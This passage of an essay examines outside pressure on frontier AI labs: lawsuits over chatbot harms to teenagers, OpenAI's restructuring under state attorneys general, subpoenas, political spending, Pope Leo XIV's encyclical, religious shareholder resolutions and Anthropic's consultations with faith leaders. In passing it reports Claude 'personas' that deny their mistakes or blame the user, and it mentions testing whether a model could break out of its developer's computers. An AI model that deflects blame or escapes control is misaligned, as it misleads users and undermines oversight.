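On the day the parents sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company added safety features straight away, but it did not bar under-18s from open-ended conversations until November 2025, after several more families had sued.

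These lawsuits probably changed the products, but it is harder to say how much of the change came from the fear of damages, because officials were pressing the same companies at the same time. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware met OpenAI's lawyers and wrote to the company about harm to children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Bonta, California's attorney general, later said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and believed that OpenAI was working quickly, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He was also deciding at the time whether to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure, so the company had an unusually good reason to please him.

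The money lost in a lawsuit would do little by itself to deter a large company. The Future of Life Institute mentions a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over child safety, which is less than Meta earns in a day. Bad publicity and the prospect of hundreds of similar cases probably matter more.

Families can also settle, as those suing Character.AI and Google agreed to do in January 2026. A settlement may well be best for a grieving family, but it usually keeps the company's internal documents from coming out at trial.

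### OpenAI's restructuring

The change to OpenAI's legal structure is the largest that civil society can plausibly claim a part in. OpenAI began as a charity, and in December 2024 it proposed to end the charity's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the charity would hold a minority stake and spend its money on health care, education and science.

In January 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California Attorney General Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI should remain a non-profit, according to Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* (2024). A coalition of California charities wanted him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets and pointed out that he could make OpenAI transfer them to other non-profits. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI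 charitable assets* put those assets at over $300 billion. Another coalition, Not For Private Gain, included former OpenAI employees and mainly wanted the non-profit to stay in charge.

These groups could write to the attorneys general, who alone had the power to act. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case were "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025, after what her office calls "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. Jennings and Bonta negotiated the details until October and agreed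 not to object to the recapitalization.

The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Question | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the non-profit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | It has approval rights over safety decisions and appoints the directors |
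| Can the attorneys general oversee it? | Yes | No | Yes, where the non-profit still has power, and on the agreed terms |
| Does the charter's promise to help a safer project still apply? | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| What is the non-profit's financial share? | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | About 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, worth $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold |

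The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) gives these promises some force. A safety committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Senior managers must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. OpenAI has to give 21 days' notice before it changes its mission or sells control, and the non-profit pays for any experts the Attorney General hires to review the change. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the Attorney General's consent. In Bovens's terms, this is an accountability relationship with a forum that can demand explanations, which the company had been planning to leave in 2024.

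Critics still found many problems. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Not For Private Gain was more positive, but noted that nearly the same people sit on both boards. The people who are supposed to resist commercial pressure also still face some of it. Other shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, although they can remove no more than a third of the board in a year, and the non-profit's right to extra shares gives it a reason to prefer fast growth.

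The campaigners may have influenced the outcome. Fortune (2025) quotes Bonta as saying that his office had investigated for a year and a half, which would put the start a few months after Public Citizen's request. In May 2025, OpenAI sent him a long letter rebutting a petition against its plan (OpenAI, 2025), so it evidently thought the petition might persuade him. The final terms also address many of the concerns in a letter Not For Private Gain had sent that month.

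None of this proves that the coalitions shaped the terms. Jennings's office says she began her review because of news about the plan, and its announcement gives the coalitions no credit, though one wouldn't expect a politician's press release to do so. Experienced charity lawyers might have drawn up much the same terms without them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing to stop the conversion and had offered $97.4 billion for the assets the charity controlled, which made it harder to set a low value on them. His lawyer attacked the final agreement as "hastily arranged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Investors also wanted OpenAI to finish quickly, which gave it a reason to make concessions to anyone who could cause a delay.

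The groups probably helped by keeping the issue public and giving the attorneys general arguments to use. They very likely could not have got the same result without two officials who had power over the company. The case also doesn't apply well to Google or Anthropic, which did not start as charities, so no attorney general can use charity law to negotiate with them over who controls their business.

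The agreement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face nine months later. In November 2026, Bonta sued both the business and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that is supposed to put safety first, Xinhua reported.

The October agreement with the state also shows how one form of outside pressure can reinforce another. In it, OpenAI promised to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. The Raine family had sued over this issue in August, and the attorneys general had written to the company about children in September.

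### Subpoenas, political money and grants

Opposing OpenAI could be expensive. In 2025, its lawyers subpoenaed at least seven non-profit critics as part of its legal fight with Musk. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode at his home. OpenAI sought his messages about SB 53, the California bill that Encode supported and OpenAI had lobbied against. The Midas Project had to answer a broad request for its communications about OpenAI's restructuring, including those with journalists.

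Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether Musk was coordinating them. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and Kwon thought it was fair to ask why. His explanation is partly reasonable, since Musk is a wealthy competitor who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. But it doesn't account for the questions about SB 53, which had no obvious connection with Musk's lawsuit. The Midas Project had not joined the case and said it had never taken money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

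The subpoenas did not stop either group from criticising the company. They may have discouraged others from writing articles or complaints, but nobody can count how many went unwritten. A subpoena costs very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a group with a handful of staff may spend weeks answering it.

Political spending puts pressure on the legislators whom critics are trying to persuade. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Spending against one candidate can discourage other politicians from sponsoring similar laws, even if that candidate wins.

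Groups that push for AI safeguards have funders too. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reports on the group's campaign to win Republican support for AI safeguards. Anthropic had given the group $20 million in February 2026. A voter might welcome the campaign and still doubt that it is independent of the labs' incentives. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a similar complaint about other organisations that warn about AI.

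A lab's political position can also change with its circumstances. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. Critics had been asking for a stronger law all along, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI would have supported them without the attack.

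Grants can put a gentler kind of pressure on critics. In July 2025, while the attorneys general were reviewing its plans and California charities were campaigning against those plans, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for non-profits. In October its foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks. Much of this money may do a lot of good, and there is no evidence that OpenAI required recipients to stay silent. But a charity that hopes for a grant has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

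Refusing all such help would also have a drawback, since independent researchers need money and access to models. The Future of Life Institute gives labs credit for supporting outside safety research. If labs paid into a common fund, like the one for Gujarat's auditors, and someone else chose the recipients, a charity could criticise a lab without risking its income.

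## What religious bodies argue and what influence they have

For premise 4, religious bodies look independent but poorly informed. A large church has its own income and doesn't need a lab's grants or models, so it can criticise a lab at less risk than a small charity or an evaluator can. But it usually knows much less about AI than an evaluator does. Unlike most of the labs' critics, Pope Leo XIV objects to how much power AI companies have, even where they use it well.

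### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out the Church's teaching on a subject, originally for bishops and now often for a general audience. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* describes Leo XIV's 82-page encyclical as authoritative teaching. Catholics are supposed to give such teaching serious weight, but it has no legal force over governments or companies. The Pillar's *'Magnifica humanitas'* explains that Leo XIV signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical responding to the first industrial revolution.

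In paragraph 95 of the Holy See's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo writes that large companies, rather than states, often control the platforms, data and computing power, and so decide who can take part and on what terms. When only a few hold such power, he argues, it tends to become opaque and escape public oversight.

In paragraph 105, Leo asks for accountability, meaning that people can find out who must answer for a decision, challenge it and get any harm put right. This is close to Bovens's definition, except that Leo doesn't say who the forum should be. He adds in paragraph 106 that invoking ethics "in the abstract" is not enough without strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do their job. He also defends adopting AI more slowly "at times". This is a milder request than a pause in development, because a society could adopt AI slowly while its labs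 went on training stronger models for their own use.

Paragraph 107 is the most direct challenge to the labs. Many safety researchers regard alignment, the work of making an AI system act in line with human values or intentions, as the central problem. Leo thinks solving it would leave a political problem unsolved if the values were still "determined by a few". Suppose a lab trained a model that followed the lab's values perfectly, and a billion people then asked it about war, abortion or how to bring up their children. The lab would influence all those conversations, and none of those people would have had a say in the values.

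Leo wants people to be able to openly discuss the ethical frameworks behind AI and hold them to "shared standards of social justice". A lab that publishes its model's principles makes that discussion possible, but it can still ignore what people say.

An obvious objection is that a few people also determine morality in the Catholic Church. Leo partly anticipates this in paragraphs 86 to 89, where he applies the same principles to the Church, admits that it has had problems with secrecy and abuse of power, and encourages regular assessment of how its ministers carry out their responsibilities. This helps answer the charge of hypocrisy. The harder problem is that Catholics, Southern Baptists and secular liberals disagree about abortion, and presumably still will after an open discussion. "Shared standards" help least on such questions, and somebody still has to decide how the model answers.

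Finally, in paragraph 110, Leo asks for AI to be "disarmed", by which he means freed from a mentality of armed competition. He finds this mentality in business and the pursuit of knowledge as well as in war, and says it produces a race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets. He says disarming AI requires giving up the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", but not rejecting technology.

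In the race model, this would amount to lowering enmity, or how much each team dreads the other's success. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 1 if enmity falls from 1 to 0.2. This improves safety more than the enforced floor of 0.5 did, and it doesn't require an inspector. But Leo would have to change what rival labs and governments want, and labs would still be under financial pressure to pay for their data centres even if they stopped dreading their rivals' success.

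Disarmament could also conflict with safety. Leo wants AI free from monopoly and accessible to all. A model that anyone can download meets both demands better than one controlled by a single company, but nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be good at designing weapons.

### Subsidiarity

Much of Leo's case depends on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should not take over what individuals, families, local communities and associations can do for themselves, but should support them and step in when the common good requires it. Catholics have mostly used the principle to resist an overbearing state. In paragraph 71, Leo applies it to technology companies, which he calls the "highest level" in digital life. He concludes that they should accept independent checks, be open about their algorithms and give people a way to seek redress.

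This stretches the older idea, because a state can compel its citizens, while a company's customers can usually leave. Leo answers that these companies have power in practice over the conditions of everyday life, and in many cases he is right. For example, a job applicant rejected by an automated filter didn't choose the filter and can't switch to another.

Subsidiarity gives some guidance about who should decide what. A school can decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot, without a higher authority deciding for it. But a school can't test whether a new model will break out of its developer's computers, so a national or international body has to. Paragraph 64 calls for stronger international institutions. The principle is less useful for cases in between. For example, it doesn't settle whether Congress should stop California from making its own rules, because each side can say that its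 level is the right one.

Leo also wants communities involved early. In paragraph 108 he asks that they contribute to "discernment and oversight", and in paragraph 109 he objects to confining them to oversight after somebody else has set the standards. Even an independent evaluator would not satisfy him if it checked a lab against the lab's own safety framework. He doesn't explain how a parish or a trade union would help write a threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, and it's hard to see how most could. They could say more about how much risk the public should accept in return for cheaper medicine, a question the FRONTIER Act would leave to a technical contractor.

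### How Leo's diagnosis differs from Olah's

Olah's complaint about incentives would mostly disappear in a lab with no investors, rivals or vain employees, but Leo's would remain because a few people would still be choosing for everyone else. Olah comes close to Leo's view when he says that computer scientists should not settle a model's character alone. However, he asks outsiders for ideas and criticism, while the labs would carry on and keep the final decision. Leo questions whether that decision should be theirs, and wants laws and institutions that could overrule them.

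At the launch, Leo XIV called it a "great sign of hope" that people could listen to each other despite their differences, and the friendly tone makes this disagreement easy to miss. He isn't asking the labs to close. In paragraph 111, he tells developers that innovation can be a way to take part in divine creation, and asks them to be open about the values they build in.

Leo and Olah also differ about the nature of AI models. In paragraph 99, Leo states without qualification that AI systems feel no joy or pain and do not understand what they produce. Olah, who had told the same audience about internal states that resemble joy or fear, left the question open. Leo separately argues against giving AI systems legal rights because doing so could obscure who is responsible for harm. That argument would hold whether or not the models feel anything, but his claim that they feel nothing is more confident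 than the evidence from inside the models supports.

### The Vatican's commission

Pope Leo XIV approved a commission on AI in May 2026. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department run by Cardinal Michael Czerny, coordinates the commission in its first year. The department's document *Pope Leo XIV* lists seven member bodies and three observers. They share research, consult experts, help local churches and watch for the dangers the encyclical describes.

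The commission's plans so far are modest. Its members first met on 17 June. As first steps, they discussed listing existing projects, collecting themes and writing guidelines for the Vatican's own use of AI (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, 2026). The commission may become a useful source of advice for bishops, but it isn't a forum in Bovens's sense because no lab has to answer its questions.

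By October, Pope Leo XIV seemed to think that the world already had enough principles. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), his address to a meeting of AI experts at the Vatican, he said that perhaps the most urgent need was for institutions able to put the principles into practice. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) quotes his request for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". On this view, premise 5 is false of moral teaching by itself, and the Pope comes close to saying so.

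### Statements from other faiths

Other religious bodies agree with Leo that people matter more than machines, but they disagree about who should act on this and how much AI anyone should build.

The World Council of Churches, whose members are mostly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox, comes closest to Leo's position. Its executive committee's *Statement on the Unregulated Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called on governments to regulate. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* the same year. The resolution asked government and business leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care, but put more weight on how Christians should use the technology. It urged them to help shape AI early instead of reacting to it later, and didn't express Leo's suspicion of concentrated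 private power.

In May 2025, two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. They wanted the country to develop AI tools quickly for purposes such as curing disease, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their objection is narrower than the encyclical and much closer to what safety researchers worry about. A lab can't easily agree with it without changing what it does, as it can with a general appeal to human dignity. White evangelicals are also among Trump's most loyal voters, so a letter from their leaders could carry more weight in his White House than one from the Vatican.

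Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023. The Vatican had launched this set of voluntary principles with Microsoft and IBM three years earlier. Leaders of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. The Rome Call has the widest religious support of any of these statements, but it is also the least demanding, since a company can sign it without agreeing to legal regulation or inspection.

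### Teaching and bringing people together

Religious bodies can influence AI by teaching their members, by bringing people together and by investing their money.

The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, including lab employees, customers and politicians. In August, Leo XIV addressed the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose annual meeting was on AI (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Legislators who take the pope's encyclical seriously can vote for compulsory audits, so Church teaching can influence the labs through people who have power over them. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, reads the encyclical as a call for citizens, governments and AI builders not to leave the big decisions to "the tech elites alone".

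Members of a religious body don't always follow its teaching. Most American Catholics reject their Church's teaching on contraception, which is far clearer than its teaching on AI. Two Catholic legislators could both accept paragraph 106 and still vote differently on the FRONTIER Act, because Pope Leo asks for independent oversight without saying who should pay the overseers.

In July the Vatican held a three-day summit on AI and nuclear disarmament at Castel Gandolfo, according to *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026). Its diplomats at the United Nations welcomed a new scientific panel on AI in June (Holy See, 2026). Rivals may accept an invitation from a pope that they would refuse from each other, but American labs would still be subject to antitrust law if they discussed release dates there.

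These meetings also show how a church can make up for its lack of expertise by consulting outsiders, and the risk in doing so. The Future of Life Institute, which grades the labs, co-sponsored the October meeting. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) describes a private session that day where the speakers included the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. Tegmark recommended what the commission might put forward. These speakers know the subject well and don't depend on the labs, but they already held views on it. If the commission hears only from the labs' critics, it may repeat one side's case, just as it might if it heard only from the labs.

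### Shareholder resolutions

Investing is the only kind of influence that gives religious bodies formal rights inside a company. An investor can propose a shareholder resolution, which shareholders vote on at the company's annual meeting. Under the US rules for the 2026 season, an investor generally had to have held at least $25,000 of the company's shares for one year, or $2,000 for three years, and had 500 words to make the case. The company must print the resolution in the voting papers sent to every shareholder unless it has grounds to exclude it, and it usually advises shareholders to vote against it.

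Nearly all these resolutions are requests, so a board can ignore even one that passes. Directors still care about large votes, because dissatisfied investors can later vote against them. A company may also offer the filer something, such as a report or a meeting, in return for withdrawing the resolution.

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of Catholic orders, Protestant denominations and other investors, grew out of a campaign against apartheid and has coordinated shareholder resolutions since the early 1970s. In 1971 an Episcopal Church resolution asking General Motors to leave South Africa won only about 1% of the vote. General Motors left in 1986, but by then it was losing money there and Congress had passed sanctions, so it's hard to say how much the church contributed.

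ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026) counts 436 resolutions from ICCR members that year. Of these, 256 went to a vote, companies left 97 off the ballot, and members withdrew 58 after reaching an agreement. These figures overstate religious activity, since 255 of the resolutions were about corporate governance and a single member, Chevedden Corporate Governance, filed most of those. Members who raised AI often asked about data centres' electricity use, which is a real problem but has little to do with whether a lab tests its models properly.

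Filing became harder that year. A company that wanted to leave a resolution off its ballot used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, whether they would object. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the staff effectively withdrew from this role and that the number of resolutions submitted fell from 951 to about 789. Amazon's ballot shows the probable effect. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve resolutions, the staff agreed on five, and four still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote (Glass Lewis, *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*).

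### Votes at Meta and Alphabet

The founders of Meta and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold special shares that carry ten votes each (Open MIC, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet*, 2024). Estimating each vote's result without those shares can show how much they matter.

The Adrian Dominican Sisters, a Catholic order that co-filed a resolution on AI's energy use at Meta, published some results as shares of both all votes and independent shareholders' votes. A resolution on child safety got 3.4% of all votes and 11.1% of independent shareholders' votes, about 3.3 times as much. The other Meta estimates in the table apply the same ratio to the totals in *Meta AGM Results*. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) gives both figures for the resolution on one share, one vote. The estimate for Alphabet's resolution on advertising applies the ratio between them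 to a total from PRI, a network of investors.

| Resolution | All votes | Estimate without the founders' special shares |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026: oversight of how it uses data for AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta, 2026: meeting climate targets despite AI's energy use | 6.9% | 23% |
| Meta, 2026: end the founder's extra votes | 26.5% | 87% |
| Alphabet, 2025: independent human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | 44% |
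| Alphabet, 2026: one share, one vote | 31% | 96% |

The founders clearly defeated the resolutions about their own voting power. The AI resolutions would have lost even without the founders' votes, although a board that answered to ordinary shareholders would find it awkward to ignore a third of them, let alone 44%. So founder control explains why these companies can disregard the votes, but not why most other investors also voted no. Those investors presumably want Meta and Alphabet to win the AI race, or at least don't think more oversight would make their shares worth more. Amazon has no special voting shares, yet it told Insurance Journal (2026) that support for a resolution on AI and energy had fallen from the year before.

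Few resolutions have dealt with the most serious risks. One that came fairly close, recorded in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asked for a committee of Alphabet's board to take formal responsibility for overseeing AI and its risks to human rights. Religious investors also differ in their concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) names Inspire Investing, a conservative Christian fund manager, among the filers of three AI resolutions that failed in June 2025. Inspire's concerns overlap only partly with those of the Dominican Sisters.

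The method doesn't work at a private company such as OpenAI, which sends no voting papers to the public. Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026, so a convent that bought $25,000 worth on the first day would have to wait a year before it could file anything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was also meant to choose most of Anthropic's directors, which would weaken shareholders' usual threat to vote them out.

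A church that owns shares in an AI company also profits when the company grows, so it is partly subject to the incentives Olah described. It could sell its shares, but the buyer would then get the votes. Religious investors have probably had the most effect through private agreements on matters that cost a company little.

### The 1980 letter on genetic engineering

Two American cases are a better test of premise 5, because enough time has passed to see what followed. In both, religious leaders challenged a powerful technology that they had not built and could not control.

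On 16 June 1980, the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically modified bacterium. Four days later, the heads of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference wrote to President Carter. They warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" and asked who would control genetic experiments and decide what counted as a benefit. They wanted a broad range of people to advise the government on its role, and they wanted Congress to revise patent law.

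An existing federal commission on medical ethics took up the question and published its report, *Splicing Life*, in 1982. The commission asked theologians what they meant by "playing God" and found, contrary to the letter's tone, that few of them thought changing genes was wrong in itself. It still concluded that the government needed lasting oversight of human genetic engineering, and it distinguished treatments that affect one patient from changes that the patient's children would inherit.

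The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, already had a committee on genetic experiments, which took on human gene therapy in the following years. It included people from outside science, published a list of points that researchers had to address, and discussed proposed trials in public. The first trial to pass this review began in 1990. So within a few years, a letter with no legal force had helped to create oversight by people who could delay an experiment.

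Two circumstances besides the letter favored a review. In October 1980 the public learned that Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. This scandal might have led to much the same review without the letter. The gene therapy industry also barely existed, so few companies stood to lose from a delay.

Congress did not act on the request that threatened profits, which was to rewrite patent law to deal with living things. In 1988 the patent office granted Harvard a patent on a mouse. Frontier labs resemble the patent holders of the 1980s more than the gene therapists, because they already have customers, investors and a great deal to lose.

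### The 1983 letter on nuclear weapons

In 1983 the US Catholic bishops approved *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter on nuclear weapons, by 238 votes to 9. They condemned attacks on civilians and could see no case in which starting a nuclear war would be justified. They accepted keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but only as a step towards disarmament, and called for the United States and the Soviet Union to halt new weapons. They also told Catholics that these policy judgements were less binding than the moral principles behind them.

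The bishops' method bears on premise 4. Over about two years, a committee under Joseph Bernardin heard from serving and former defence officials as well as critics, and the bishops published drafts for public criticism. They had no access to secret war plans but still made a detailed argument. When President Reagan's national security adviser assured them that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such", they pointed to reports of 60 military targets in Moscow alone. Striking those targets would kill an enormous number of civilians, whatever the planners intended.

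In Bovens's terms, the government had given an account to a forum that could not compel it to. Officials did this because the administration did not want to lose the support of about 50 million American Catholics. They also had a reason to argue their case, because the bishops were willing to change their text when an argument persuaded them.

The letter seems to have changed some minds. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, compared surveys from before and after it. The share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on weapons rose from about a third to just over half, while Protestant opinion hardly changed. The difference makes general news a less likely explanation, though a single jump in a survey is weak evidence.

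The bishops' letter did not change American nuclear policy. The House of Representatives voted for a nuclear freeze the day after the bishops approved the letter, but it had been debating the freeze for weeks under pressure from a large protest movement, and the Senate later rejected it. Congress released money for a new long-range missile the same month, and American missiles began to arrive in West Germany in November. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Reagan won more than half of the Catholic vote in 1984, so most Catholics did not vote on military spending, whatever they thought about it.

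A conference of bishops could apply the method to AI, though the result would be harder to repeat. It could publish a draft judgement on a specific practice, such as a lab's promise to delay a dangerous model only if its competitors are careful too, and invite the labs to reply before the final version. The labs would have no duty to reply, but one that has publicly asked for moral critics would find its silence hard to explain. A written reply would give employees and legislators specific statements to hold the lab to.

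## When AI companies consult religious leaders

The American bishops of 1983 chose their own subject, questioned officials and published their drafts. Today, AI companies often initiate their meetings with religious leaders, which affects what those leaders can do for people outside the meetings.

A religious leader can advise a company on how its model should behave, criticise what the company has done, or improve its reputation, and the same person can do all three. For example, a theologian might suggest how the model could better answer grieving users, tell a reporter that the company's staff are sincere, and object to its work for the army. A company that asks for advice can also benefit mainly from being seen with a religious leader.

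Four questions help to tell these roles apart. They are simpler versions of the questions about the independence of technical evaluators.

| Question | Adviser | Critic | Someone lending a good name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | Usually the company | The critic | Whoever organises the event |
| Who pays? | The company may | Somebody else | Often the company, in hospitality or access |
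| Who may speak publicly? | The adviser may agree to keep secrets | The critic must be free to | Praise reaches the public, while doubts may not |
| What happens after a disagreement? | The company decides | The critic publishes it | It usually stays private |

There is nothing wrong with advising a company for pay, in confidence, on the questions it asks, as its lawyers do. But people could easily mistake a bishop in this role for a critic of the company, a mistake they don't make about its lawyers.

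### Anthropic's meetings

Anthropic's contact with Catholic thinkers began with an email. According to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026), in October 2025 a colleague introduced Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, to Olah, who was "looking for Catholic voices". Camosy contacted Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center. Green visited Anthropic in December with Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest who writes about AI. In January Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have. The constitution listed Green, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official, among its outside commenters.

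The meetings then grew. On 30 and 31 March, fifteen Christian scholars met at least four Anthropic employees in San Francisco, according to AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, an account by one of the fifteen, Greg Cootsona. In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, describes two days in April with rabbis, Buddhist teachers and other investors. By 19 May, people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups had taken part, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026).

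Anthropic hopes these discussions will inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude, and the behaviours it tests for. It also wants to tell its guests what it knows about frontier AI and what it thinks people should do about the dangers. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told ABC News (*To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026) that staff at her meeting first explained their models in plain terms, and then the visitors responded. They covered topics ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot in reading lessons.

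The company set the agenda and mostly asked about Claude. Green recalls a lively discussion of the "personas" that can exist within Claude, some of which deny their mistakes or blame the user. Faith leaders suggested offering Claude something like confession, because a model trained on internet text may not have learned that forgiveness is possible. Camosy remembers questions about Claude's moral status, human work and war.

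These are worthwhile subjects for advisers. In February, between two of the meetings, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped most of its firm promises to pause. Theologians have argued for centuries about when someone may break a promise, but Green, Camosy and Cootsona have not mentioned the rewrite when describing their discussions.

Most participants who have spoken publicly came away impressed. Sullivan compared Anthropic's culture to that of a good college campus, though according to an essay from the Cosmos Institute, she saw little sign in early 2025 that religious ethics mattered to the company. Cootsona found the staff humble and heard one of them admit that they couldn't answer the big questions themselves. These accounts are decent evidence that the staff were listening, but weaker evidence of what religious thinkers in general would make of Anthropic, because the company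 chose its guests and people who thought the whole enterprise was wicked would probably have declined.

The guests also had doubts. Some of the Christians wondered at first whether Anthropic wanted political allies, according to *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' extract from a Washington Post article. Green told Scientific American, in *The pope is warning about AI*, that everyone at his session wanted to listen, but that it wasn't clear what anyone should do with what they had heard. Cootsona concluded that AI companies don't make their decisions in a single room, so advisers who persuaded everyone they met might still change very little.

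Some guests became allies, whether or not Anthropic intended it. In March, Camosy led a group that filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department. National Catholic Reporter (2026) counts fourteen Catholic scholars behind the brief, including Green, and quotes their view that Anthropic had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen". They might well have taken the same position without ever meeting anyone from the company, since Catholic teaching covers weapons and war extensively. Still, anyone weighing the brief would want to know that some of the people behind it had been advising the company.

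### Dinners and confidentiality

The New York Times published a long investigation of AI companies' meetings with religious leaders on 29 September 2026. *NYT* (Hale, 2026), a Catholic writer's commentary on the investigation, repeats its finding that many of the scholars were under nondisclosure agreements. In April, an Anthropic executive took a group of religious thinkers to dinner at an upscale San Francisco restaurant with a tasting menu. Their gifts included a mug, a handwritten thank-you note, and an orange-bound copy of Claude's constitution. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under these agreements "all while wining & dining them to the max".

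Even small gifts from an AI company may influence the religious leaders it consults. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug company, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often. The meals may not have been the cause, since sales staff might visit doctors who already like the drug. A theologian with a university salary also has less to gain from Anthropic than an evaluator that needs access to its models. A sensible precaution would be for the religious leaders' own institutions to pay for their travel and dinner, which most could afford.

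Confidentiality matters more. The March meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there. Cootsona could therefore publish a detailed account, including messages in which Claude had called itself broken and apologised for its "complete and utter failure". A nondisclosure agreement can forbid such an account. Labs have fair reasons to protect unreleased models, and people speak more freely in private, but an agreement that covers a guest's advice would also stop the guest from revealing that the lab had ignored it.

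Around 2018, after scandals at Facebook made ethics a popular subject in Silicon Valley, Green and his colleagues helped Google and other companies develop ethics materials. He told Religion News Service that some of those other companies later "had trouble with ethics", and that he still can't talk about the work. The public therefore can't find out whether those companies followed his advice. A confidentiality agreement that protected only technical details, and for a fixed period, would leave advisers free to publish their own recommendations.

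### The reminder tool

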